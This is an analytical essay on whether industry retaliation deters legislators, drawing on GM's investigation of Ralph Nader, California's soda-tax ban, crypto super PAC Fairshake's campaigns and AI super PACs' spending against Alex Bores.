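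*A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a Federal Highway Administration history, reports that GM hired a lawyer shortly before the book came out in November to arrange an investigation that might discredit Nader. The lawyer chose Vincent Gillen, a former FBI agent who ran a detective agency. Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold* reported that Gillen told his staff to look into Nader's politics, friends, drinking, drug use and sex life. They contacted almost 60 friends and relatives, pretending to check a job applicant's background. They asked why Nader was unmarried and looked for signs that Nader, the son of Lebanese immigrants, was antisemitic. Nader also described harassing telephone calls and approaches by young women who seemed to want to compromise him. GM and Gillen denied using women in this way.

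On 10 February 1966 Nader testified before the subcommittee. The next day two men followed him into a Senate office building and asked a guard where he had gone. The guard became suspicious, and a police lieutenant told the men to leave. When the subcommittee's chief counsel, Jerome Sonosky, heard about it, he told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed."

Morton Mintz of the Washington Post and James Ridgeway of The New Republic wrote about the investigation, according to The New Republic's *Nader and the Corvair*. On 9 March GM admitted to a "routine investigation" of whether Nader was working for people who were suing the company over the Corvair. There were more than 100 such lawsuits, so GM had some reason to ask. But it did not need to know about Nader's girlfriends to find that out, or to determine whether the car was safe. At a televised hearing on 22 March,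 GM's president, James Roche, maintained that the company had a right to gather facts for litigation, but he apologised to Nader and, Time reported, promised that GM would not investigate its critics in future.

Nader's book, until then a steady seller, became a bestseller. In June the Senate passed a vehicle-safety bill by 76 to 0, and in August the House approved the final version by 365 to 0. The law required the government to set safety standards, banned the sale of new cars that did not meet them and made manufacturers tell owners about defects, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). It was much stronger than the bill Johnson had proposed.

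Nader also sued, and his lawyers obtained a recording that Gillen had secretly made of a conversation with GM's lawyer. The conversation included the explanation that GM wanted something on Nader "to get him out of their hair, and to shut him up". GM had defended its conduct by citing its right to collect evidence, and Nader used the same right to obtain proof of GM's motive.

Even so, New York's highest court found that only some of Nader's allegations, if true, would amount to an invasion of privacy. Wiretapping would, and close surveillance might, Chief Judge Stanley Fuld wrote in *Nader v. General Motors Corp* (1970). Questioning his friends, making threatening calls and sending women to proposition him would not, though these could support a separate claim for deliberately causing emotional distress. GM settled that August for $425,000 without admitting wrongdoing. Nader used the money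 to set up watchdog groups, according to The Auto Channel's *The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Acts* (2016), and went on to found many others, including Public Citizen.

Most likely, Congress would have passed some law without the GM scandal, and the scandal made it stricter. The hearings were already a year old, and Johnson had sent his proposals to Congress a week before GM admitted anything. But a Fortune reporter quoted in Quillette found that many supporters of the bill considered GM's behaviour the "most important single factor" in creating a climate for a tough law.

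The law's benefits are also uncertain. The Center for Auto Safety, another group that Nader inspired, estimated in 2015 that the law had helped save more than 3.5 million lives. But deaths per mile driven had already fallen by 80 per cent between the early 1920s and the late 1950s, so some of the later improvement would probably have come without it.

### When an attack backfires

GM's attack backfired only because people found out about it, partly by luck. Nader had suspected for some time that someone was following him but was reluctant to say so, and more careful detectives might never have alerted the guard. An open attack, such as an election advertisement, leaves no scandal to uncover unless its sponsors have hidden who they are or what they want.

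It also mattered that Nader was a sympathetic target. Time reported that Ribicoff told him the detectives "haven't found a damn thing wrong with you". If they had found an affair, the newspapers might have written about that instead of the investigation. The detectives did learn of his connections with the lawyers who were suing GM, according to Quillette. GM would have been much harder to condemn if it had published only those connections, in its own name.

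Finally, the people angered by the scandal had the power to act. Ribicoff had a subcommittee, a television audience and a safety bill moving through Congress, and he complained that the detectives had started investigating him too. A scientist whom a company discredits when no bill is pending may get plenty of sympathy but no new law. These conditions come from one famous case, so they are a hypothesis to test on others.

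### Replies and remaining disagreements

A lawful attack can still do harm. Black accepted that the railroads' campaign had injured the truckers, and protected it anyway. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill will care how much a hostile campaign could hurt, not whether a court would allow it. The constitutional argument limits the remedies, because the government cannot simply ban the spending, but it does not settle how much oversight the spending deters.

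Equal spending by the two sides also does not protect every individual. Bores had more than twice as much outside money behind him as against him, but the next legislator to consider an AI bill cannot be sure of similar help, because donors may prefer a prominent champion to an obscure committee member. Advertisements in favour of a bill also do not help a small charity pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena.

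The Nader case may give a misleading impression of how often attacks fail, because GM's attack on him became famous by failing. Nader told the Academy of Achievement that GM had used the same detectives to watch about 25 other critics. This is only his word, but if it is true, the one well-known attack is the one that backfired, and there is little record of whether the other critics went quiet.

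The two camps disagree partly about values, which no count of bills can settle, but they also disagree about facts. They differ on whether legislators who have only watched an attack then sponsor fewer or weaker bills than similar legislators elsewhere, and on whether money that an industry holds in reserve has any influence. Ansolabehere and colleagues could not test the influence of reserve money with data on donations. It is also unclear how many attacks succeed without becoming public, and whether money from the other side arrives early and reliably enough to reassure the people who need it.

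## Whether campaign money has deterred legislators: soda taxes and cryptocurrency

California's drinks industry and the US cryptocurrency industry have both used election money to publicly pressure legislators, whose later votes are on record. In 2018 the drinks companies threatened to make almost every local tax in California harder to pass unless the state stopped cities from taxing soda. In 2024 the crypto companies spent heavily against two prominent Democrats, then boasted about defeating them. Both industries got much of what they wanted, but legislators' fear explains more of the drinks industry's success than of the crypto industry's.

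### The soda-tax bargain

Between 2014 and 2016, Berkeley, San Francisco, Oakland and Albany adopted taxes on sugary drinks. When other Californian cities began to consider them, the American Beverage Association, the industry's trade group, sponsored a measure for the November 2018 ballot that would have required two-thirds of voters to approve any local tax. At the time, a tax that paid for a city's general budget needed only a simple majority. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office found that about half of the local taxes voters had approved since 2012 would have failed under the proposed rule, according to KFF Health News' *Under Pressure, California Lawmakers Ban Soda Taxes For 12 Years*.

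State filings showed the trade group had put $7 million into the measure since January, while the unions and cities opposing it had spent little more than $500,000. KFF Health News' *Another Soda Tax Bill Dies. Another Win for Big Soda* later put the industry's spending on the measure at $8.9 million.

The trade group and one of the state's largest unions then negotiated a compromise. On Saturday 23 June legislators unveiled a bill that barred new local taxes on groceries, including soda, until 2031 and let the four cities keep theirs. They passed it the following Thursday, the last day the sponsors could withdraw the ballot measure. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill, and the sponsors withdrew the measure within minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California bans local soda taxes* (2018). The Assembly had voted 70 to 2 in favour and the Senate 21 to 7, with 11 senators not voting,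 as the roll calls in LegiScan's *CA AB1838* (2018) show.

Assemblyman Kevin McCarty called the bill "a terrible decision that we're making" but supported it because the ballot measure would have been worse. Senator Scott Wiener voted against it but said that colleagues who gave in to the industry's "nuclear weapon" were being perfectly reasonable. Sacramento's mayor, Darrell Steinberg, who was planning a local sales tax, told KQED that "sometimes you have to do what's necessary to avoid catastrophe". Brown wrote to the Assembly that only four cities were considering a soda tax, whereas the ballot measure would have affected all 482. Some Republicans opposed the deal because they liked the two-thirds rule and wanted people to vote on it.

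This is unusually clear evidence of deterrence, because legislators who disliked the ban voted for it and named the threat as their reason. The industry was threatening the money for libraries, parks and emergency services, not the legislators' seats, so even a legislator with no fear of losing an election had reason to give in. The threat was also credible, because the sponsors had already gathered their signatures and the vote would go ahead unless they stopped it. As in the iceberg model, the companies never had to pay for the full fight, here a statewide election campaign.

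### How the threat reached the cities

California's constitution lets cities with their own charters run their "municipal affairs", including local taxes, so the state could not be sure that its ban would bind them. The 2018 law therefore included a penalty. A charter city would lose all its sales tax revenue if it taxed soda and a court ruled that it had a constitutional right to do so.

The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Cultiva La Salud v. State of California* (2023) describes the law's effects in two cities. In Stockton, a charity had collected more than 6,000 signatures for a soda tax and arranged to meet the city council. It gave up when the law passed because sales taxes supplied about 35 per cent of the city's general fund. Santa Cruz had already put a soda tax on its 2018 ballot, but the council removed it. The council reconsidered the tax in 2021 and thought the penalty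 was probably unconstitutional, but decided it could not risk losing a fifth of its general revenue if it was wrong.

A health charity and a Santa Cruz councillor sued. The American Beverage Association and other trade groups urged the court to wait until a city had passed a tax. The judges replied that the penalty might deter every city from passing one, in which case nobody could challenge it. They struck down the penalty in March 2023 because it "improperly uses the threat of crippling penalties to chill charter cities", but did not decide whether the ban itself was valid.

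Santa Cruz then returned to the ballot, Fortune reported, and in November 2024 its voters approved a soda tax with just over 52 per cent of the vote, according to Santa Cruz Local. The sequence is close to an experiment, because the same city wanted the tax before the threat, dropped it twice under the threat and adopted it once the court had removed the penalty. The ban was still law in 2024, so the penalty had been the main thing holding the city back. In June 2026 a trial judge ruled that state law does not override charter cities' soda taxes, as ChangeLab Solutions' *A Victory for Local Voters and SSB Taxes* (2026) reports. The City of Santa Cruz's *Court Rules in Favor of Santa Cruz SSB Tax* (2026) warned that the industry would probably appeal. That November Berkeley's voters doubled their own tax, with 76 per cent in favour in the early count, according to Berkeley vs. Big Soda's *Berkeley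 Voters Approve Measure AA, Expanding Nation's First Sugary Drink Tax* (2026).

It is harder to tell whether the bargain also frightened state legislators away from later bills. In 2019 they failed to pass bills for a state soda tax, a health-warning label and a ban on sodas at supermarket checkouts. In 2021 a bill to undo the 2018 deal did not get a hearing. Its author, Adrin Nazarian, worried that the deal had sent "a signal to all the industries" that the tactic worked. But statewide soda bills had also failed before 2018, including one that Anthony Rendon, later the Assembly's speaker, co-wrote in 2015. Rendon said it was "simplistic to pin it on contributions". Between 2017 and 2020 the drinks companies had given money to about five-sixths of the legislature, so goodwill toward the companies could explain the later inaction just as well as fear of them.

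Giving in also protected the legislators less than they had hoped. The California Court of Appeal noted that after the drinks industry withdrew its measure, other sponsors began trying to put a nearly identical one on the ballot.

### Fairshake's first campaign

The cryptocurrency industry had many opponents in government at the start of 2024. The exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had sued several of the largest companies. The industry responded by funding Fairshake, a super PAC with one affiliate supporting Republicans and another supporting Democrats. By May 2024 the three groups had raised $102 million, mostly from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Cryptobros United* (Claypool, 2024) reports that four of the eight corporate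 donors had settled SEC charges or were still fighting them.

Fairshake's first big target was Katie Porter, a Democratic member of the House who was running in the primary for an open Senate seat in California. It spent about $10 million against her, a third of what Lawyers, Guns & Money says she spent on her whole campaign. The advertisements called her a liar and a bully but did not mention cryptocurrency. After Porter lost and complained about billionaires' attack ads, Fairshake's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, thanked her "for giving Fairshake credit for your loss". (Vlasto now also heads the AI super PAC Leading the Future, as Molly White, a writer who tracks both industries' political spending, has reported.)

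The attack on Porter is an imperfect example of retaliation, because she had done little to provoke the crypto industry. She favoured strict financial regulation but had taken no real position on crypto, according to Mueller (2025), in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*. People in the industry told Mueller that Fairshake chose some races because it expected to win them and wanted the headlines. One described an effort to build a "mystique", so that politicians would think "You should never dare cross them". Fairshake rejected this account and said it judged candidates only by whether they would help pass crypto legislation. If the insiders are right, Fairshake claimed credit for some defeats that would have happened anyway.

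Sherrod Brown of Ohio was a much more obvious target. He chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was an outspoken critic of crypto. Fairshake's Republican affiliate spent $40.1 million to help Bernie Moreno beat him in November 2024. Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate", as White recalled in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who took over the committee, said that the industry had "put Bernie Moreno in the Senate". The money may have decided a close race, but Brown was also a Democrat defending a seat in a state Donald Trump had won in 2020.

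Fairshake also spent about $20 million to help two Democrats, Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan, win Senate seats. *Crypto's strategy of lies and terror*, published by The Nerd Reich, reports that a person familiar with the group had told *The New Yorker* that it would help its friends, but "if you are anti we will tear you apart". Because Fairshake made the promise and the threat together, it is hard to tell which influenced a given legislator.

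### The votes of July 2025

In July 2025 the House voted on two bills the crypto industry wanted. The GENIUS Act set rules for stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The Clarity Act would divide oversight of most other crypto assets between the SEC and a smaller agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Critics said it would weaken regulation.

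Fairshake made sure members knew what was at stake for them. In the week of the votes, it disclosed that it had more than $140 million in hand, and a nonprofit linked to it said Clarity was "the most important vote members will take this Congress", according to NOTUS's *The Cryptocurrency Industry Wants CLARITY When Congress Returns*. The same nonprofit had commissioned polling in 20 swing districts held by Democrats. Punchbowl News' *Crypto’s sniffing around Democratic swing districts* described the polling as a warning to the party's leaders.

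Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Break Everything*, analyze 212 Democrats, of whom 102 voted for GENIUS and 78 for Clarity. They describe the 78 votes for Clarity as more than double what people had expected. But Mueller (2026) points out in *Crypto, and its cash, gets snarled in the Senate* that 71 House Democrats had already voted for an earlier version of Clarity in May 2024. Between the two votes, Fairshake spent $40 million in Ohio, Brown lost, and support among House Democrats grew by only seven votes.

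That comparison could overstate or understate the effect of the money. The 2024 vote came after Porter's defeat, so fear may already have raised the figure of 71. By 2025, the election had replaced some members, and crypto's champion was President Trump, whose family was making money from it. That gave Democrats a new reason to vote no, and without it more of them might have switched. There is also no comparison group of legislators who faced the same bills but not the money.

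Legislators could also vote for these bills because they wanted crypto regulated. Ritchie Torres, a Democratic sponsor of Clarity, argued that the alternative was to leave crypto "dangerously unregulated". Shaw and Moore report in *After Receiving Millions in Crypto Support* that industry money had supported Torres and two other Democrats who urged colleagues to back the bill. The three may have done so out of gratitude, or the industry may have supported them because they already agreed with it.

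### What the regression measures

Ferguson and colleagues tried to find out which Democrats voted yes, and whether crypto money helped to predict it. They used logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes with only two values. If p is the chance that a member votes yes, their equation is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁(Hispanic share) + β₂(high-income share) + β₃(ideology 1) + β₄(ideology 2) + β₅(money).

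The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of a yes vote. A member with a 50 per cent chance of voting yes has odds of 1, and one with a 75 per cent chance has odds of 3. The two shares describe the member's district, and the two ideology scores come from the member's other votes. Money is measured in thousands of dollars, so the GENIUS estimate of 0.002 for β₅ means that each extra $1,000 increased the odds by about 0.2 per cent. For Clarity the increase was 0.1 per cent, which was just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (p-value 0.051, against 0.008 for GENIUS).

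These effects are easier to judge in larger sums. For a member who would otherwise have had an even chance of voting for GENIUS, the rounded coefficient implies roughly the following:

| Net crypto money | Odds multiplied by | Chance of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| $100,000 | 1.22 | 55% |
| $500,000 | 2.72 | 73% |

More than half of House Democrats had received less than $10,000, and 80 per cent less than $100,000. Even if the whole association is causal, the money that members received could have made much difference to only about 40 of them. Democrats were also more likely to vote yes if they were more conservative or if their districts had more wealthy or more Hispanic households. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that the Hispanic share mattered because advocates promised cheaper ways to send money abroad.

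These results do not measure fear, because the money variable is contributions to a member plus outside spending in the member's favour, minus spending against the member. A Democrat who received nothing scores zero, whether they were terrified by what happened to Brown or never thought about Fairshake. If the threat had frightened every member equally, it would have raised the constant, β₀, without affecting β₅. The variable also includes money through the end of July 2025, about two weeks after the votes, so it could include a few rewards for voting yes.

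The study indirectly tests whether fear affected votes. Members who had won narrowly should worry more about a hostile campaign, but neither a member's margin of victory nor the presidential vote in their district helped predict how they voted. This counts against the idea that Democrats in marginal seats were voting to protect themselves in the general election. It doesn't rule out fear of a primary like Porter's, which can threaten members even in the safest districts.

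An earlier study by some of the same researchers came closer to showing that money changes behaviour. It followed Democrats who had voted for the Dodd-Frank Act, the law that tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, and found that each additional $100,000 from the financial industry raised the odds of a later vote to weaken it by 13.9 per cent. Because these members had originally supported the law, prior agreement with the industry is a less convincing explanation for their later votes. But this study also measured the effect of receiving money, so it doesn't show whether fear of industry attacks deters legislators.

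### Legislators who changed position

Individual cases give better evidence of deterrence than the totals. Brown had "softened his posture" on crypto by the time he ran for the Senate again in 2026, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto*, and his campaign said he would "keep an open mind". Chris Pappas, a New Hampshire Democrat also running for the Senate, had voted against two pro-crypto bills in 2024. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group backed by Coinbase, raised his rating from F to A within eight months. Neither man said he was afraid, but Brown softened after losing to a $40 million campaign, so he had at least considered the risk of opposing the industry.

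Other Democrats resented the pressure and made up their own minds. Minutes before the House votes, Sydney Kamlager-Dove told NOTUS that threatening to go after members over a single vote was "a bullying tactic". She then voted for GENIUS and against Clarity.

The money had less success in the Senate. The Banking Committee approved its version of Clarity in May 2026, but its Democrats voted 9 to 2 against it. Fairshake had some $125 million to spend, but Axios' *Progressives scorch Gillibrand over crypto* (2026) reported that negotiators were still stuck in late July, mainly over ethics rules for politicians who profit from crypto. One industry executive told Mueller that the Senate had to vote so that the super PACs would know whom to support. Democratic offices replied that if the industry forced a vote, they would never engage on the bill again. Industry allies accused the Democratic leader,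 Chuck Schumer, of stalling to keep crypto money out of the campaign, while Democrats said they wanted a bipartisan deal first. If the industry's allies were right, the threat of campaign spending was encouraging Democrats to avoid a recorded vote rather than to support the bill.

Together, conviction and reward probably explain more of the House votes than fear does. Many Democrats supported such a bill before Brown lost, their general ideology predicted their votes well, and the industry had given large sums to a minority of them. Fear more likely explains why candidates changed their tone in expensive Senate races, where Fairshake had shown what it could do.

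### The 2026 elections

Fairshake won another prominent victory in May 2026, when Al Green of Texas lost his primary. Green sat on the House Financial Services Committee and had voted against both GENIUS and Clarity. Fairshake's Democratic affiliate spent more than $4 million supporting his opponent, Christian Menefee. Afterwards, Fairshake said that "anti-crypto hostility carries real electoral consequences" and called itself the "difference-maker", according to Gizmodo's *Crypto’s Most Powerful PAC Sends a Warning to Politicians*.

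Green had other problems. Republicans had redrawn Houston's districts, which forced him to run against Menefee, another sitting member. Green was 78 and Menefee 37, and The Texas Tribune reported that the age gap became a campaign issue. Menefee won nearly 70 per cent of the vote, and the $4 million is unlikely to explain so large a win by itself. Still, legislators elsewhere may have noticed only that a critic of crypto had lost.

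The most expensive threat failed in November, when Brown won a Senate seat despite the $64 million the crypto industry spent to defeat him. The industry attacked him even though he had softened his position, which weakens the incentive for other legislators to give in.

Fairshake nevertheless told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. White separated the races by how competitive they were and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went on candidates who lost.

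Safe races account for most of Fairshake's high win rate. On White's count, which differs slightly from Fairshake's, the group won 84 of 92 races, or 91 per cent. It would still have won 80 per cent if it had lost every competitive race, and could have expected about 90 per cent if it had chosen sides in those races by tossing a coin. Fairshake had claimed a similar rate, 91 per cent, after the 2024 elections. The record in competitive races does not measure the effect of the money either, since some of the ten winners would have won without it.

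Spending on safe candidates can still help the industry, because it rewards allies who will be in Congress and may remember the support. But a legislator wondering whether to oppose the industry would learn more from races in which crypto money opposed a serious candidate than from the 92 per cent figure. The industry's record in those races is mixed. In Illinois it spent $10.3 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic nomination for the Senate, but she won. In Nebraska it spent almost $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent, who lost to the Republican incumbent.

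White argues that much of crypto's leverage came from legislators' belief that it was dominant, and that the 2026 results have badly damaged that belief. The damage may be smaller in primaries. Fairshake lost three of the four competitive general elections it entered, but $30.8 million of the $48.5 million that crypto super PACs spent in competitive primaries and runoffs supported winners. Members in safe seats, who have little to fear in the general election, may still stay quiet to avoid a well-funded primary opponent.

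## Whether campaign money has deterred AI legislators

In its first big fight with a state legislator, over California's SB 1047 in 2024, the AI industry relied on lobbying and publicity rather than election spending. Some opponents claimed that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how others might misuse a model. The bill did require developers to certify safety information under penalty of perjury, but State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, replied that perjury means knowingly lying, not making an honest mistake. Legislators later removed the perjury provision. Investors also warned that the bill would crush start-ups, although it mainly covered models that had cost more than $100 million to train. Critics had a stronger argument about openly released models, because developers cannot control what others do with them.

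Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version of Wiener's SB 1047, as Rogelberg recounts, but Newsom vetoed the bill as too broad and likely to stifle innovation. The campaign against it had mostly attacked the bill rather than Wiener, so it was opposition rather than retaliation, even where its claims were false. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which required less of developers, and Newsom signed it that September. Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and that is enough to explain the lighter requirements without assuming he feared the industry.

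### The campaign against Alex Bores

Election money entered the dispute in August 2025, when the super PAC network Leading the Future launched with $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties (Fortune, 2025). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that its funding later reached $125 million and lists its donors as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders. The network wants Congress to set a single national standard for AI. It openly targets people as well as proposals, since its stated mission is to oppose policies that stifle innovation "and those who support that agenda" (WYSU, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, 2026).

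In October 2025, Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future named him as its first target in November. New York's legislature had passed his RAISE Act in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul was still negotiating changes to it. The attack could therefore influence those negotiations as well as punish Bores for writing the bill.

One early advertisement argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, but later ones concentrated on Bores's old job at Palantir, a data company whose software US immigration authorities use. Newsday (2026) reported that Bores said he had quit over the company's immigration work. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was a donor to Leading the Future, so the network probably did not object to the work itself.

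Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that both sides tailored their political messages to the audience. One of Leading the Future's affiliates praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Committees funded by the rival Public First network praised Trump to some audiences and criticised him to others. Many of the advertisements did not mention AI. This weakens the defence that election spending lets voters judge a legislator's record.

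Bores soon had rich supporters as well. Public First's Democratic arm entered the race in February 2026 with $450,000, after Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, set up a super PAC called You Can Push Back. Larsen told Newsday that the decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates". (The threats came from Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president and investors fund, rather than from the company itself.)

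The publication Transformer followed the spending in Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* and later in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Nguyen (2026), in *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*, gives its totals on the day of the primary. Together with the February report, they show how quickly the balance changed:

| Date in 2026 | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores |
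|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $0.45 million (Public First only) |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $0.6 million (Public First only) |
| Early June | $4.17 million | $5.5 million |
| 23 June | $8.15 million | $19.4 million |

Bores won 35.0 per cent of the vote and lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, who won 39.1 per cent. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, but Leading the Future had not opposed him. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

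### How much his supporters spent

Published totals for spending on Bores's behalf range from $13 million to more than $20 million, mainly because they count different groups. Sledge found that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million on the race. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million of that, which leaves about $13.1 million for Public First. This matches the roughly $13 million reported in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

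WYSU, which carried NPR's report on the race, puts total spending by groups linked to OpenAI or Anthropic at more than $23 million. The extra $2 million nearly matches the spending of Dream NYC, a super PAC that started with a large donation from an Anthropic employee. Transformer's total also includes Larsen's group.

| Groups counted | Spent for Bores | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | about $13 million | Sledge; NOTUS |
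| Public First and Dream NYC | about $15 million | WYSU's $23 million, less the spending against Bores |
| These two, Larsen's group and possibly smaller ones | $19.4 million | Transformer, in Nguyen |
| All AI and technology groups | about $21 million | WYSU's $29 million, less the spending against Bores |

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*, attributes $15 million to Public First alone, probably by including Dream NYC. WYSU reports that Larsen's group spent $3.3 million, which brings the three groups' total to about $18.2 million, still roughly $1 million less than Transformer's total. Late filings or spending by smaller groups could account for the difference.

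Calling all of this Anthropic's money is also misleading. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit that funds the network's super PACs, but on condition that none of it is spent on elections. Brad Carson, who runs the nonprofit, told Newsday that it had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic's first gift. He also told CNBC that employees of OpenAI and Google had donated (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). But the nonprofit does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check who paid for the advertisements. Even a restricted gift can free other money for campaigning.

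The supporters' methods also deserve scrutiny. Nguyen reports that Politico New York verified at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts that posted in favour of Bores, and found evidence suggesting a connection with Larsen's group, which declined to comment. Leading the Future also has undisclosed funding, because its affiliate Build American AI does not have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's findings, says that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group believes this broke the disclosure rules.

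### A warning, a backfire or a company feud

Before the vote, The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* interpreted the race as either a fight within the AI industry over which companies would influence future law or an attempt by some of its members to make an early and brutal example of an opponent. The result suggested that the attack may have helped Bores.

In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) described the campaign against him as a warning and wrote that the outcome would show other politicians whether anyone could check AI at all. Molly White similarly told WYSU that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, so the super PACs were mainly sending a message to other candidates. She said whichever side won would use its victory as a threat.

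The choice of target supports this interpretation. Lasher, Bores's main rival, had backed the same law, so defeating Bores was unlikely to give the industry a friendlier vote. Carson said of the two candidates, "We win either way." Even if Leading the Future thought Bores would be a more effective champion of regulation than Lasher, $8 million is a lot to pay for that difference alone.

The network says in its defence that it supports regulation but objected to Bores's version. It opposed his original bill but accepted the weaker one that became law. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) reports that the network also endorsed three Democrats who had all said AI needs regulation, so it does not punish everyone who wants rules. But CNBC reports that it spent the $8 million largely because Bores had pushed for a stricter law. The campaign was therefore retaliation, although it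 was lawful and the policy disagreement was real.

The warning may not have been convincing, because the network had a weak claim to Bores's defeat. NOTUS called it one of the network's first victories in a competitive election, but Lasher was the expected winner. Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had endorsed him, and a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. Unlike Fairshake after its victories over Katie Porter and Sherrod Brown, Leading the Future did not boast. When Axios asked about the result, the group's co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework.

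The claim that the attack backfired comes partly from people with an interest in it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The day before the primary, the journalist Kelsey Piper took the same view in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026), arguing that the crypto industry's playbook does not work for AI. Liz Smith, a Democratic strategist, told Nguyen that Bores "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity" before the companies targeted him.

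The polls make it less likely that the attacks simply backfired. In early March, when the attackers had outspent Public First by more than three to one, polls for Leading the Future and for another candidate, George Conway, both put Bores at 11 per cent. Public First's poll put Bores first, at 20 per cent. Each poll's sponsor had a reason to prefer its result, but the first two suggest that nearly $2 million of attacks had done little to help him. By 21 May, an Emerson College poll had him about level with Lasher. His supporters had greatly increased their spending in the meantime, and he had also had more than two months to campaign.

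A better explanation is that the attack helped Bores indirectly, by attracting attention and donors. Larsen said it prompted his own spending, and Public First's founders created it to counter Leading the Future. But if Transformer's figures were up to date, Bores's supporters spent almost $14 million between early June and the primary, against $4 million from his attackers, and he still finished four points behind. Opponents also used the money against him. Jack Schlossberg, who came third, told Bores he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", and Leading the Future called him bought and paid for. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* said it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt his chances.

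Schlossberg's phrase is partly true, because the two companies compete for staff, customers and investors, and both had an interest in the rules. But the two sides did not divide neatly by employer. According to Transformer's figures from early June, Bores had received $57,500 in 21 contributions from OpenAI employees and $73,800 in 30 contributions from Google employees. Anthropic employees had given more, $186,000, but employees may disagree with their company's leaders about regulation. Even if commercial rivalry was a motive, Leading the Future could have wanted both to hurt Anthropic's favoured candidate and to frighten other legislators.

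The most relevant fact for other legislators may be that an $8 million attack did not ruin Bores. He became nationally known, attracted a great deal of support and came second in a crowded race, but he lost even with $19 million in backing.

### The November elections

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had not yet faced voters, according to CNBC. Public First had lost only one of its 11 races, the one in which it backed Bores. But Kovacevich, the technology lobbyist, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway. Their high success rates, like Fairshake's, are therefore weak evidence that the money made a difference.

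The networks then became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42 per cent of it on the Bores race. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had reported in July that Leading the Future still had $31 million in cash. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centres and feared for its jobs.

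Two super PACs in the Leading the Future network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, according to Stan. Citation Needed's tracker page, *Leading the Future*, later put the figure at $5.2 million. This was the most they spent on a competitive general election, and Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

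Stan, citing Fortune's tally of the closest races, reports that most Republicans supported by either network lost. That partly reflects a good year for Democrats, who won control of Congress, so the results don't show that AI money caused the losses or that voters were choosing between the two networks' policies. But Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that opposition to data centres helped shape key races and that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although its own candidates also fared badly.

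AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the whole election cycle, according to White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. The same tracker attributes $37.6 million across 50 races to Leading the Future:

| Leading the Future's spending | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | 50% |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | 28% |
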